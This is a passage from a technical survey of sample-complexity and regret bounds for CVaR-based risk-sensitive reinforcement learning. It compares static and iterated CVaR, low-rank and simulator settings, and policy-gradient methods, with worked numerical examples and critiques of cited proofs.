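Chen's leading term is the largest of the three, ignoring constants and logarithms, when

K ≥ S²A²H⁴/α² and K ≥ S³AH²/α.

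The first condition is stricter when α is small. It requires α to be at least SAH²/√K, which is 0.004 with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 10¹² episodes. The lower bound holds for much smaller values of α, down to about SA/K.

Between these limits, the upper and lower bounds do not match. For example, if α shrinks like K^(−0.7), the lower bound grows like K^0.85 and the upper bound like K^0.95. If α shrinks like K^(−3/4) or faster, the upper bound grows at least as fast as K and so gives no useful guarantee, although the lower bound still allows sublinear regret. Bandits have no such gap, because the second term in the Bernstein-UCB bound is of order A/α, which is smaller than the first term once K exceeds A/α.

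Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) closed the corresponding gap for the mean return in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, transitions may differ between steps, and the best rate is √(SAHK) when returns lie between 0 and 1. A modified version of MVP attains this rate without the long initial period that UCBVI needs. Earlier analyses needed that period because a table of transition probabilities has S² entries for each action, and their proofs required enough data to estimate every entry. The term S²AH in Chen's theorem has the same origin. The bound of Zhang and colleagues still contains the fifth power of a logarithm under the square root. For S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, this factor raises the number of episodes at which the bound gives an average regret of 0.1 from 40,000 to about 3 × 10¹², if the unspecified constant is 1.

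The K^(1/4) term may also be avoidable for CVaR. Chen applies the same argument to a 2025 method by Wang, Liang and co-authors, which runs a risk-neutral algorithm on the augmented state. Suppose the total error G of that algorithm, measured as a shortfall, is at most √(C₁ Σₖ vₖ) + C₂. The sum of the variances is at most αK + G, so

G ≤ √(C₁(αK + G)) + C₂.

G now appears on both sides. Solving for it and dividing by α gives a CVaR regret of at most

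2√(C₁K/α) + (C₁ + 2C₂)/α.

If C₁ and C₂ grow only logarithmically with K, there is no K^(1/4) term. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of a similar form for the mean, with a second term of order SAH after rescaling. Their theorem assumes finitely many states, but the augmented state includes a continuous budget. An extension would have to share the transition estimates across budgets, as CVaR-UCBVI does, and keep the second term small.

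## Large state spaces and other ways of collecting data

The tabular bounds grow with the number of states S. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it would try nearly every action in a given state at most once, and the bounds would be useless. Theorems for such problems replace S with the size of a simpler hidden structure. The average regret still shrinks like 1/√K, but its proven dependence on α is 1/α instead of 1/√α, so the number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret grows like 1/α². Methods that use neural networks have weaker guarantees or none.

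### Low-rank transitions

Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-Rank MDPs*, proved the first bound of this kind for static CVaR. They assume that the transition probabilities at each step h factor as

P_h(s′ | s, a) = ⟨ψ_h(s′), φ_h(s, a)⟩,

where ψ_h(s′) and φ_h(s, a) are vectors of d numbers that the learner does not know. For example, an action may lead to one of d hidden situations, with the next observation depending only on the situation. Then φ lists the probabilities of the situations, and ψ lists the probability of the observation s′ in each of them. There can be infinitely many observations. A table of S states is the special case d = S, with one situation per state.

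The learner also needs a list F of candidate pairs (ψ, φ) that contains the true one. The number of episodes grows only with ln|F|, so the list can be very long. In each iteration, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, ELA, does the following:

1. It runs the current policy up to some step, takes random actions there and records the transitions. It repeats this for the different steps, which takes about H episodes.
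2. It chooses the pair in F under which all the transitions recorded so far are most likely.
3. It computes an exploration bonus for each state and action from the chosen features φ̂.
4. It plans in the fitted model on the augmented state, subtracting the bonuses from the shortfall, and picks the best starting budget.

The bonus is proportional to √(φ̂ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̂), where Σ is the sum of φ̂φ̂ᵀ over recorded actions plus λ times the identity matrix. If every state-action pair had its own unit vector, the square root would equal 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of times the pair was recorded. With other features, the bonus is small if the learner has recorded enough actions with similar features, even in a state it has never seen.

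For returns between 0 and 1, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best CVaR is of order

H⁵A²d⁴ ln(|F|/δ)/(α²ε²),

up to further logarithms. Zhao and colleagues state the bound with H⁷ because their returns can be as large as H. The powers of A and d are the same as for Rep-UCB, the risk-neutral algorithm that ELA extends. The only lower bound they could compare with in terms of α and ε is the tabular one, of order 1/(αε²), and they leave the gap open.

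Two computations are hard. Zhao and colleagues simply assume that the learner can find the most likely pair in F. If the features come from a neural network, training may find only a good fit and not the best one. The other computation is planning with a continuous budget and a huge state space. A second version of the algorithm, ELLA, rounds the rewards to multiples of υ and fits the shortfall by linear regression on episodes simulated in the learned model. Its running time is polynomial, of order

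H¹⁹A³d¹²/(υ¹⁰α⁶ε⁶)

in the units of the paper, apart from logarithms and the search through F. With H = 10, A = 4, d = 10, α = 0.01, rewards in multiples of 0.1 and an error of a tenth of the largest return, this is about 6 × 10⁵⁴ operations.

### Reducing CVaR to ordinary reinforcement learning

ELA applies a risk-neutral algorithm to the augmented state. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, turn this into a general recipe for every objective of the form

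max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] },

where u is a utility function. CVaR has u(t) = min(t/α, 0), and other choices give the mean-variance objective or a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. For a fixed b, the agent's only reward is u(X − b) at the end of the episode, which for CVaR is minus the shortfall divided by α.

Before each episode, the underlying learner reports an estimated value for every starting budget. The outer algorithm picks the budget b̂ with the highest sum of budget and estimated value, and the learner plays the episode from there. The learner has to meet two conditions. Its estimates must be optimistic for all starting budgets, up to a small slack. The total amount by which they exceed the true values of the policies it plays must also grow more slowly than K, whichever budgets the outer algorithm picks. Let G be a bound on this total, measured as a shortfall. The two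 inequalities used for CVaR-UCBVI then give

CVaR regret ≤ G/α + total slack.

The factor 1/α is the largest size of u. For an equal mix of the mean and CVaR at α = 0.05, the factor is 10.5 instead of 20. Unlike CVaR alone, the mix also gives the agent a reason to keep collecting reward after it has used up its budget.

Wang, Liang and colleagues apply the recipe to three learners. The first two, UCBVI and Rep-UCB, estimate a model of the transitions, and the budget adds nothing to estimate, as in CVaR-UCBVI. The third, GOLF, doesn't use a model. It keeps every candidate value function that fits the data and acts on the most optimistic one. Because the value also depends on the budget, the proof requires the return to have a finite number m of possible values, and the bound depends on m.

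GOLF also works when the hidden state has a small part that the actions affect and an arbitrarily large part that changes by itself, such as the clouds in a robot's camera image. The number of episodes then depends on the number Z of values the small part can take, not on the size of the large part. The table gives the number of episodes for each case, omitting constants and logarithmic factors such as ln|F|. The example uses α = 0.01, ε = 0.1, H = 10, A = 4, S = d = Z = 10 and m = 11.

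| Learner | Structure | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | S states in a table | SAH/(α²ε²) | 4 × 10⁸ |
| Rep-UCB, as in ELA | low rank | H⁵A²d⁴/(α²ε²) | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| GOLF | low rank, m returns | H²mdA/(α²ε²) | 4.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| GOLF | small controllable part, m returns | H²mZA/(α²ε²) | 4.4 × 10¹⁰ |

GOLF needs far fewer episodes than Rep-UCB here, but there is no efficient way to search its set of value functions. It also requires a class of functions that is closed under the Bellman update on the augmented state, a stronger condition than containing the correct value function. However, its bound is a true regret bound. Wang, Liang and colleagues point out that the Rep-UCB result leaves out the random actions taken during training, so it is not a regret bound, although Zhao and colleagues present it as one.

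All four rows contain 1/α². As with CVaR-UCBVI, the recipe's leading term improves to order √(K/α) if the bound on G depends on the variance of the shortfall. Wang, Liang and colleagues proved this improvement only for returns with a density bounded below. Their GOLF bounds require returns with finitely many values, which have no such density, so the two results could not be combined. Chen removed the density assumption, which removes this conflict.

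Chen's version still requires exactly optimistic estimates, which Rep-UCB does not provide. Wang, Liang and colleagues cite recent variance-dependent bounds for low-rank models with the mean as the objective. Extending these bounds to the augmented state would reduce the leading term in the number of episodes by a factor of about 100 at α = 0.01.

### Exploring before the reward is known

A learner may have to explore before anyone has chosen a reward function. *Risk-Sensitive Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Ni, Liu and Lai, 2024) studies this problem in the tabular setting. The learner first collects episodes without rewards, then receives a reward function and must find a policy with good CVaR from the recorded transitions alone. The guarantee must hold for every reward function.

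The learner computes an upper bound on the error in the expected shortfall that holds for all policies, budgets and reward functions at once. At the last step, the bound for an action is proportional to √(β/N), where β is of order S, up to logarithmic factors. At earlier steps, the learner adds the average of the largest bound at the next state. It always takes the action with the largest bound, and stops when the bound at the start of the episode is at most αε/3. The planning phase uses the recursion on the augmented state with rounded rewards.

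The tail fraction α appears only in the stopping rule, where it is multiplied by the accuracy ε. Data collected for α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 therefore also serve for α = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, or for α = 0.01 and ε = 0.5. Ni and colleagues prove that data collected for one α suffice for every larger α at the same accuracy. The learner therefore needs only a lower limit on the final α in advance.

For returns between 0 and 1, the upper bound on the number of episodes is of order S²AH²/(α²ε²), and the lower bound is of order S²A/(αε²). The extra factor of S compared with a known reward appears because an unknown reward can depend on any next state, so the learner must estimate the whole distribution of next states. In the example, the bounds are 4 × 10¹⁰ and 4 × 10⁶ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

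The lower bound follows from adding a new first step to any risk-neutral problem. With probability α the agent enters the original problem, and otherwise it goes to a state that gives the maximum reward at every step. The worst α share of episodes are then those that enter the original problem, so the CVaR of a policy equals its mean return there. Only these episodes provide information about the original problem, so the learner needs 1/α times as many episodes as the original problem requires on its own.

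The same step turns other risk-neutral lower bounds into CVaR lower bounds. In a low-rank model, it raises d by at most one, so it gives the factor 1/(αε²) that Zhao and colleagues expected there but did not prove.

Ni and colleagues tested their method on a 21 × 21 grid with 20 steps per episode. After 30,000 recorded transitions, planning with the estimated probabilities gave a CVaR of 4.258 at α = 0.05 and 4.954 at α = 0.95, compared with 4.308 and 4.960 for the true probabilities. Both differences are below the target of 0.1, but the theorem does not explain this. The grid has 35,280 combinations of step, position and action, more than the number of transitions, and the error limit must have been thousands of times too large to meet the stopping rule. The upper bound for this problem is about 5 × 10¹⁵ episodes.

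### Learning from a fixed data set

In offline learning, the learner must rely on data that someone else has already collected and cannot try new actions. Optimism would be harmful because the learner could never correct an overestimate. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) therefore uses pessimistic estimates on the augmented state. It covers the same family of objectives as the reduction, in the tabular setting with deterministic rewards.

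The guarantee depends on the risk measure through the largest possible value on the augmented state, which for CVaR is proportional to 1/α. For example, suppose a pessimistic learner adds √(L/N) to the estimated shortfall of an action with N records, where L = 10. At α = 0.01, the resulting penalty in CVaR falls to 0.1 only after ten million records of that action.

### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient method changes the parameters of a policy, usually the weights of a neural network, in the direction that most improves the objective. For CVaR, differentiating the threshold formula gives

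gradient = −(1/α) · E[(b − R)⁺ · g],

where R is the return, b is its α-quantile and g is the gradient of the log-probability of the episode. The minus sign makes episodes with a large shortfall less likely.

In the basic estimator, an episode contributes only if its return is below b, which happens with probability at most α. If the length of g is at most G, the squared length of an episode's contribution averages at most G²/α, so n episodes give an error of about G/√(αn). The method therefore needs about 1/α times as many episodes as a risk-neutral one to reach the same precision. At α = 0.01, a batch of 256 episodes contains on average fewer than three from the worst 1%, and about 8% of batches contain none.

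A larger batch does not help if the gradient is zero. Suppose an episode returns 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. At α = 0.05, CVaR is 0 whenever more than 5% of episodes fail. Reducing the failure rate from 50% to 10% leaves CVaR at 0, so the gradient cannot guide the agent toward that improvement.

The gradient version of Wang, Liang and colleagues' reduction avoids this by training on starting budgets drawn at random from the m possible returns. With a starting budget of 1, every failure adds to the shortfall, even when half of all episodes fail. After each update, the outer algorithm chooses the budget with the best estimated value.

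Earlier guarantees for CVaR gradients concerned local optima or the limit of infinitely many updates. Wang, Liang and colleagues prove convergence to the best CVaR at a known rate when the return has finitely many values. For the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly it changes the policy, the average gap after K updates is of order mH/(αK). With m = 11, H = 10 and α = 0.01, this is 0.1 after 110,000 updates, ignoring constants. This version of the result assumes that each policy's values are known exactly, so K is not a number of episodes. The paper also proves that a lower bound on the policy's CVaR never falls between updates, except because of estimation errors.

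The paper's experiments use a two-step problem like the earlier example. The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The best plan is to gamble after a 0 and take the sure 0.5 after a 1.

| Method | CVaR at α = 0.25 | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy that ignores the first reward | 0.50 | 1.00 |
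| Optimistic learner (UCBVI) | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 1.12 ± 0.03 |
| Natural policy gradient | 0.71 ± 0.08 | 1.12 ± 0.03 |
| Best possible | 0.75 | 1.125 |

Three gradient methods with small neural networks also reached 0.75 at α = 0.25. They first settled on a policy that ignored the first reward at around 2,000 steps, and found the best plan only at around 8,000. Even in this tiny problem, training was often unstable when the policy network received the budget as a single number, so the experimenters gave it a separate input for each possible budget. The experimenters also had to penalise policies that became too deterministic, because otherwise the gradients vanished.

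### Distributional learning with optimistic exploration

Distributional methods estimate the whole distribution of the remaining return for each state and action. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) adds exploration by shifting this distribution, as CVaR-UCB does for a bandit arm. The learner lowers the estimated distribution function by c/√N, where N is the number of times it has tried that action in that state, and then takes the action with the highest resulting CVaR. In continuous problems, a second network replaces this count with an estimate of how familiar the state and action are.

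The theory covers only evaluating a fixed policy in the tabular setting. Keramati and colleagues prove that the shifted updates converge and that, with a suitable c, the resulting CVaR estimate is at least the true CVaR for every α, with high probability. They do not prove a regret or sample complexity bound for learning a policy, and the updates may not converge when the learner chooses actions by their CVaR.

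The method also learns a policy that doesn't depend on the reward collected so far. In the two-step problem above, the gamble has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.25 when evaluated at the second step, so the learner would always choose the safe option and reach 0.50 instead of 0.75. Keramati and colleagues accept this loss for simplicity and report that such policies usually still perform well.

Experiments compared the optimistic learner with the same distributional learner exploring by occasional random actions. One test was a chain of 25 decisions about replacing a machine. Never replacing it has a lower average cost than replacing it at the end (about 8 versus about 10), and the lowest of any policy, but the cost varies much more. The optimistic learner quickly found the policy with the best CVaR. It also learned faster in a simulator of HIV treatment, with a choice among four drug options every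 20 days. An existing CVaR gradient method performed poorly even on the machine problem, though it had many settings to tune.

In a type 1 diabetes simulator, the learner chose insulin doses after meals. Keramati and colleagues tuned both methods on one simulated patient and tested them on three others. The table shows the share of training episodes with dangerously low or high blood sugar, averaged over ten runs.

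| Patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Some of the difference may come from the random doses rather than slower learning. These tests, like the neural-network test of the reduction, used α = 0.25. A quarter of episodes lie in the tail, so the results give little evidence about how well either method handles failures that occur once in a hundred episodes.

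## Applying CVaR at every step of an episode

Iterated CVaR applies the tail average to the value of the next state at every step, instead of once to the total return. This makes planning easier but learning from episodes much harder. The best regret bounds grow like α^(−(H+1)/2), and no algorithm can avoid a factor of α^(−(H−1)/2) in general. At α = 0.1 and H = 10 steps, the unavoidable factor is about 30,000, compared with about 3 for static CVaR. The exponential growth disappears if the learner can start a simulator in any state.

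### A Bellman equation for tail averages

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define the best value of each state by

V_{H+1}(s) = 0,

V_h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + CVaR_α(V_{h+1}(s′)) },

where s′ is the random next state after action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) is fixed and known. At α = 1, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for the mean.

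The agent needs to look only at the current state and step because of two properties of CVaR. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises CVaR by that amount, so the reward already collected cannot change which action is best. Raising the value of a next state never lowers CVaR, so the agent should act optimally from every next state onwards. The plan therefore stays optimal when the agent recomputes it later, which is not true of static CVaR. There is also no remaining budget to track. Planning takes about as much computation as planning for the mean, plus the time to sort the next states by value at each step.

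### Three plans in opposite orders

The following plans have two random steps and a reward only at the end. The tail fraction is 0.1.

- The first plan relies on a main system and a backup. The main system fails with probability 0.1 at the first step, and the backup then fails with probability 0.1 at the second. The return is 0 if both fail and 1 otherwise.
- The second plan leads with probability 0.1 to a mediocre state, where the return is 0.5. Otherwise it leads to a promising state, where the return is 0 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise.
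- The third plan always returns 0.4.

| Plan | Probability of a return of 0 | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main system and backup | 1% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Promising state | 4.5% | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| Sure return | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Once the main system has failed, failures of the backup make up the entire worst tenth of outcomes, so the value of that state is 0. That state makes up the entire worst tenth at the first step, so the value of the whole plan is also 0. In the promising state, returns of 0 make up only half of the worst tenth, so its value is 0.5. The mediocre state also has a value of 0.5, and so does the plan.

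Iterated CVaR thus prefers a plan that fails in 4.5% of episodes to one that fails in 1%. It also differs from static CVaR with a smaller tail fraction, as Du and colleagues point out. The second plan has an iterated CVaR of 0.5, but its static CVaR at tail fraction α² = 0.01 is 0.

The iterated CVaR also depends on when the agent receives information. If the agent learned about the main system and the backup in a single step, the iterated CVaR of the first plan would be 0.9 instead of 0, even though the distribution of returns would be the same.

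### An adversary with a new allowance at every step

Applying the dual form of CVaR at each step turns the objective into a robust one. Deng, Khan and Zou use this in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. An adversary may replace the transition probabilities p(s′) by any others that sum to one and satisfy

new probability of s′ ≤ p(s′)/α.

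The iterated CVaR of a policy is its lowest expected return when an adversary can change the transition probabilities at every step, multiplying each by at most 1/α. This limit is the same at every step, whatever happened before. For static CVaR, the product of the multipliers along a whole path can be at most 1/α.

In the first plan, the adversary raises both failure probabilities from 0.1 to 1. The product of the two multipliers is 100, ten times the limit under static CVaR. In the second plan, the adversary can raise the failure probability in the promising state only from 0.05 to 0.5. Under static CVaR, it can do more damage in that state by halving the state's probability at the first step and then multiplying the failure probability by 20, which keeps the product at 10. So neither objective is always more cautious than the other.

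### The case for each objective

Du and colleagues recommend iterated CVaR for tasks where some states are unacceptable, such as medical treatment or flying an unmanned helicopter. At any moment, a sensing or control failure may keep the helicopter from taking the intended action, and the policy should prevent a crash even then. They think static CVaR suits finance, where a bad situation means a higher cost rather than fatal damage.

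Du and colleagues also argue that iterated CVaR prefers actions with a smaller probability of catastrophe. Their example compares two treatments, one that leads to death in 0.25% of cases and one that does so in 0.01%. At α = 0.05, with death as a cost of 1, the iterated CVaRs of the cost are 1 and 0.2, which favors the second treatment. They calculate static CVaRs of 0.43 and 0.501, which would favor the first. But the second figure should be 0.2, because 98% of patients on that treatment recover fully, so the worst 5% includes some of them. Both objectives therefore choose the safer treatment, and the plans in the table show that iterated CVaR does not always prefer the smaller probability of catastrophe.

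Iterated CVaR still protects the agent after something has gone wrong, whereas static CVaR can accept a terrible position if the agent rarely gets into it. But static CVaR has a direct meaning for whole episodes, while an iterated value of 0.5 does not measure how often an episode goes badly. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, treat the choice as a modeling decision, because caution at every step can be desirable or excessive depending on the application.

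### Why learning from episodes takes so long

A state that the agent almost never reaches can still determine the iterated CVaR of an episode. Du and colleagues build their lower bound from a chain of states s₁, …, sₙ, with n below H/2, and three final states that give rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.2 per step until the episode ends.

1. From s₁, the agent moves to s₂ with probability μ, where μ lies between α and 1/3. Otherwise it goes to one of the final states.
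2. From each later state before sₙ, it moves one state along the chain with probability μ and otherwise goes to the best final state. The choice of action makes no difference so far.
3. In sₙ, the agent chooses among A actions. The best one leads to the worst final state with probability α − η, and the others do so with probability α. Otherwise the agent goes to the middle final state.

Moving along the chain is the worst outcome at each step, and its probability is above α. The tail at every step therefore consists entirely of that move, so the value of the whole episode equals the value of sₙ. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, a wrong action in sₙ lowers this value by Δ, which is of order η/α.

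As in a bandit, the learner needs on the order of 1/(αΔ²) tries of each action to find the best one. But the agent reaches sₙ in only a share w = μ^(n−1) of episodes, so this takes about A/(αwΔ²) episodes. Until then the learner loses about Δ in most episodes, including those that never reach sₙ, because regret depends only on the chosen policy. The hardest Δ for K episodes gives a regret of order

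√(AK/(αw)).

Du and colleagues also state a lower bound of order √(AK/α^(H−1)). A chain in which the agent advances with probability exactly α at each step gives this rate. The agent must advance H − 2 times to reach the choice of action, so it gets there in a fraction α^(H−2) of episodes. The choice itself adds another factor of 1/α inside the square root.

The table shows the number of episodes that this rate suggests for 4 actions and an average regret of 0.1, ignoring constants.

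| Steps H | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 5 | 4 million | 40 billion |
| 10 | 4 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10²⁰ |

For static CVaR with 10 states, the corresponding numbers are 40,000 and 400,000 for any H.

### The matching algorithm

Du and colleagues' algorithm, ICVaR-RM, estimates the transition probabilities from counts and plans with the Bellman equation above. To each estimated CVaR it adds an exploration bonus of (1/α)√(L/N) for returns between 0 and 1, where N is the number of tries of the action and L is a logarithm. For large K, the regret is at most of order

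min{ 1/√w, 1/√(α^(H−1)) } · S√(AHK)/α,

up to logarithms. Here w is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any state at a given step.

The proof traces estimation errors back to the start of the episode. At each step, CVaR puts all its weight on the worst α share of next states, so it multiplies the weight of a state by at most 1/α. A state that the agent reaches with probability v at step h therefore has weight at most v/α^(h−1) in the objective. The weight also cannot exceed 1, so it is at most v/w. These bounds give the two terms in the minimum, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns them into square roots.

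The exponential growth thus requires a state that is both decisive and hard to reach. If every policy has at least a 0.01 probability of reaching each state it can reach at all, the minimum is at most 10, regardless of episode length. When the exponential term applies, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of S√H/α. Closing this large gap would not remove the exponential growth.

In Du and colleagues' simulations, ICVaR-RM had much lower regret than a risk-neutral algorithm and one based on exponential utility. The simulations ran for up to 10,000 episodes, and the results were averaged over 20 runs. All the states at a given step had the same transition probabilities, so no single rare state determined the value, and the simulations did not test the exponential case. Du and colleagues write that regret rose with α and that this matches their bound, although the bound falls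 as α rises.

### Many states and human feedback

A compact model of the transitions removes the number of states from the bound but leaves the exponential factor. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, first assume that the transition probabilities have the form

P_h(s′ | s, a) = ⟨θ_h, φ(s′, s, a)⟩,

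where the learner knows the features φ but not the d numbers in θ_h.

The threshold formula makes this model useful for CVaR. For a fixed threshold b, the expected shortfall of the next state's value is a linear function of θ_h, so the learner can estimate θ_h by regression. For the regression, it uses the threshold at which the current estimate is most uncertain, so that it eventually explores all the directions that matter. It then computes CVaR by trying the thresholds on a grid. With returns between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of order

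√((d²H² + dH⁴)K/α^(H+1)),

up to logarithms. Chen and colleagues also give a lower bound of order d√(K/α^(H−1)), so the dependence on K is nearly optimal, and so is the dependence on d when d is large compared with H². With d = 10, H = 10 and α = 0.1, the upper bound allows an average regret of 0.1 until about 10¹⁸ episodes, even without constants and logarithms.

For a general class of transition models, the learner keeps every model that fits the data and acts on the most optimistic one. The bound becomes √(D·H²K/α^(H+1)). Here D measures the size of the class by combining the number of distinguishable models with the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of observations in a row that can each be hard to predict from the earlier ones.

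In a third version, the learner sees only a person's comparisons with a fixed reference episode, as in Ni and Lai's setting, and keeps all reward functions that explain the answers well. A difficulty is that the answers depend on the total reward, whereas the objective applies CVaR at every step. With regret divided by H, as before, the unknown reward adds a term of order

√(D_R·HK/(m·α^(H+1))),

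where D_R measures the size of the class of reward functions. The constant m is the smallest slope of the curve that relates a difference in total reward to the probability of a preference. For the standard logistic curve, with single rewards in [0, 1] and 10 steps, m can be as small as 0.00005, which multiplies this term by about 150. The exponential factor, α^(−(H+1)/2), is about 300,000 at α = 0.1.

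### Learning from a simulator

Deng, Khan and Zou let the learner draw a next state for any state and action it chooses. Their process never ends, and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon. The learner draws N samples for every pair, estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them. For single rewards in [0, 1], the total number of samples it needs is at most of order

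SA/((1 − γ)⁴α²ε²),

up to logarithms. The lower bound is of order (1 − γα)SA/((1 − γ)⁴αε²), which has one factor of 1/α less when α is small. Returns can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) here. If one rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, the power of 1/(1 − γ) falls from 4 to 2 in both bounds. For S = 10, A = 4, γ = 0.9, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, they are then 4 billion and 40 million samples.

The bound grows only as a power of the horizon because errors from different steps add instead of multiplying. CVaR is a weighted average of the next states' values, so an error of at most E in those values changes it by at most E. Estimating the transition probabilities adds an error of order 1/(α√N) at each step for returns in [0, 1]. The total error in a fixed policy's value is therefore at most of order 1/(α(1 − γ)√N).

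When α is at least γ, Deng and colleagues prove the risk-neutral rate SA/((1 − γ)³ε²). This case involves little risk aversion. At γ = 0.9, α must be at least 0.9, so even over 10 steps the adversary can multiply the probability of a path by at most 2.9.

The two settings differ exponentially because a simulator gives the learner direct access to rare states. In the chain with branches of probability α, a learner with a simulator can start in the state where the choice matters. With 4 actions, α = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1, it needs on the order of 4,000 samples. Without a simulator, an agent running 10-step episodes reaches that state on average once in 100 million episodes, so collecting the same number of samples takes about 4 × 10¹¹ episodes.

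The difference comes from access to a simulator, not from discounting. In an episode of H steps, the same argument gives a total error of order H/(α√N), which also grows only in proportion to the horizon. A learner without a simulator needs about N/w episodes to collect N samples from a state that it reaches with probability w, which explains the factor 1/w in Du and colleagues' bound on the number of episodes. Deng and colleagues describe their bounds as tighter than those of Du and colleagues, but the lower bound for episodes implies that no learner without a simulator could achieve them in general.

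### One factor of 1/α or two

Mortensen and Talebi also assume a simulator. They apply optimized certainty equivalents at each step, the same family of objectives that Wang, Liang and colleagues' reduction covers. The number of samples depends on how negative the utility u becomes at the largest possible loss. For CVaR with rewards in [0, 1], their bound for finding a good policy is SA/((1 − γ)⁶α²ε²) samples, which is weaker than Deng and colleagues' bound. For entropic risk, which weights losses exponentially, the bound grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) even with a simulator.

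Mortensen and Talebi claim a lower bound for CVaR that contains 1/α², which would mean that the second factor of 1/α is necessary. The proof does not support this for small α. It uses a state that leads to a good outcome with probability (1 + α)/2, but one step requires this probability to be at least 1 − α, which holds only if α is at least 1/3. If the probability is set to 1 − α instead, the same argument gives a factor of 1/α.

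Bernstein's inequality shows that one factor is enough, at least if the horizon is fixed. For a given list of next-state values in [0, 1], Wang and colleagues' two-sided bound puts the error in CVaR at order 1/√(αN) for large N. Apply this to the true optimal values, which do not depend on the samples. If E is the largest error in the estimated optimal values, each step adds at most 1/√(αN) and passes on at most γE, so

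E ≤ (1/√(αN))/(1 − γ),

up to constants and logarithms. Estimating all the optimal values within ε therefore takes on the order of SA/((1 − γ)²αε²) samples for returns in [0, 1].

A policy that acts on estimated values can lose more than the error in those values, but Mortensen and Talebi prove that the loss is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the error. This factor raises the number of samples sufficient for a good policy to the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁴αε²). This bound improves on Deng and colleagues' bound when α is smaller than (1 − γ)², and it contradicts the claimed lower bound when α is far below (1 − γ)⁴. It remains open whether a single bound can combine one factor of 1/α with Deng and colleagues' dependence on the horizon.

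### The worst path

As α goes to 0, iterated CVaR tends to the lowest possible total reward. Du and colleagues call this limiting case worst-path learning. The bounds above diverge in this limit, although the difficulty of a fixed problem stays bounded. Let p_min be the smallest positive transition probability. Once α is at most p_min, the worst possible next state always has probability at least α, so CVaR equals the minimum value over all possible next states and reducing α further does not change it.

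The learner then only has to find out which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. With a simulator, a next state of probability p_min fails to appear in N samples with probability at most exp(−p_min N). Setting N = ln(SA/δ)/p_min makes it likely that the worst next state has appeared for every state and action. The learner then knows the best policy exactly, after a total of

(SA/p_min) · ln(SA/δ)

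samples. Deng and colleagues prove a bound of this order and a matching lower bound, up to logarithms. Neither contains ε or γ. With 10 states, 4 actions, p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 270,000 samples, while the general upper bound at α = 0.001, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 is 4 × 10¹¹.

Without a simulator, Du and colleagues' algorithm MaxWP assumes that the only possible transitions are those it has seen. It needs no exploration bonus, because a missing transition can only make an action look too good. The agent then keeps choosing that action until the bad transition appears or another action looks better. With returns in [0, 1], the total regret is at most of order

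Σ over (s, a) of ln(SA/δ)/(υ(s, a) · p(s, a)),

for any number of episodes. Here υ(s, a) is the smallest positive probability with which any policy tries action a in state s during an episode, and p(s, a) is the smallest positive transition probability after it. In a long chain, υ can be as small as p_min^(H−1), so the bound can still grow exponentially with H, but α no longer appears in it.

Without a known lower limit on p_min, no number of samples is enough to guarantee a good policy. Mortensen and Talebi prove this with two versions of a problem. In the first, an action always leads to a good state, while in the second it does so with probability p and otherwise leads to a bad state. The worst-case values of the two versions are far apart for every p below 1. But in the second version, N samples all lead to the good state with probability p^N, and the learner then cannot tell which version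 it is in. To be right with 95% confidence in both, it needs at least ln(10)/ln(1/p) samples. That is 2.3 million if the bad state has a probability of one in a million, and the number grows without limit as that probability shrinks. This explains why Du and colleagues could bound the regret of MaxWP but had no rule for when to stop and declare a policy optimal.

### CVaR over an endless run

Long-run CVaR, a different objective for processes that never end, averages the worst α share of all single-step rewards. If an agent receives a reward of 0 in 1% of steps and 1 in the others, its long-run CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.8, whether the zeros are evenly spread or come in bursts.

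The threshold formula gives the best value as

max over b of { b − (1/α) · min over π of the long-run average of (b − rₜ)⁺ },

where rₜ is the reward at step t. For a fixed b, each step has its own shortfall, so the planner faces an ordinary average-cost problem and does not need to track a remaining budget. The bounds for episodes and discounted rewards do not give a learning rate for this objective. Such a rate would also have to account for how long a single bad action can affect later rewards, since neither discounting nor the end of an episode limits its effect.

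## What the bounds certify about a trained agent

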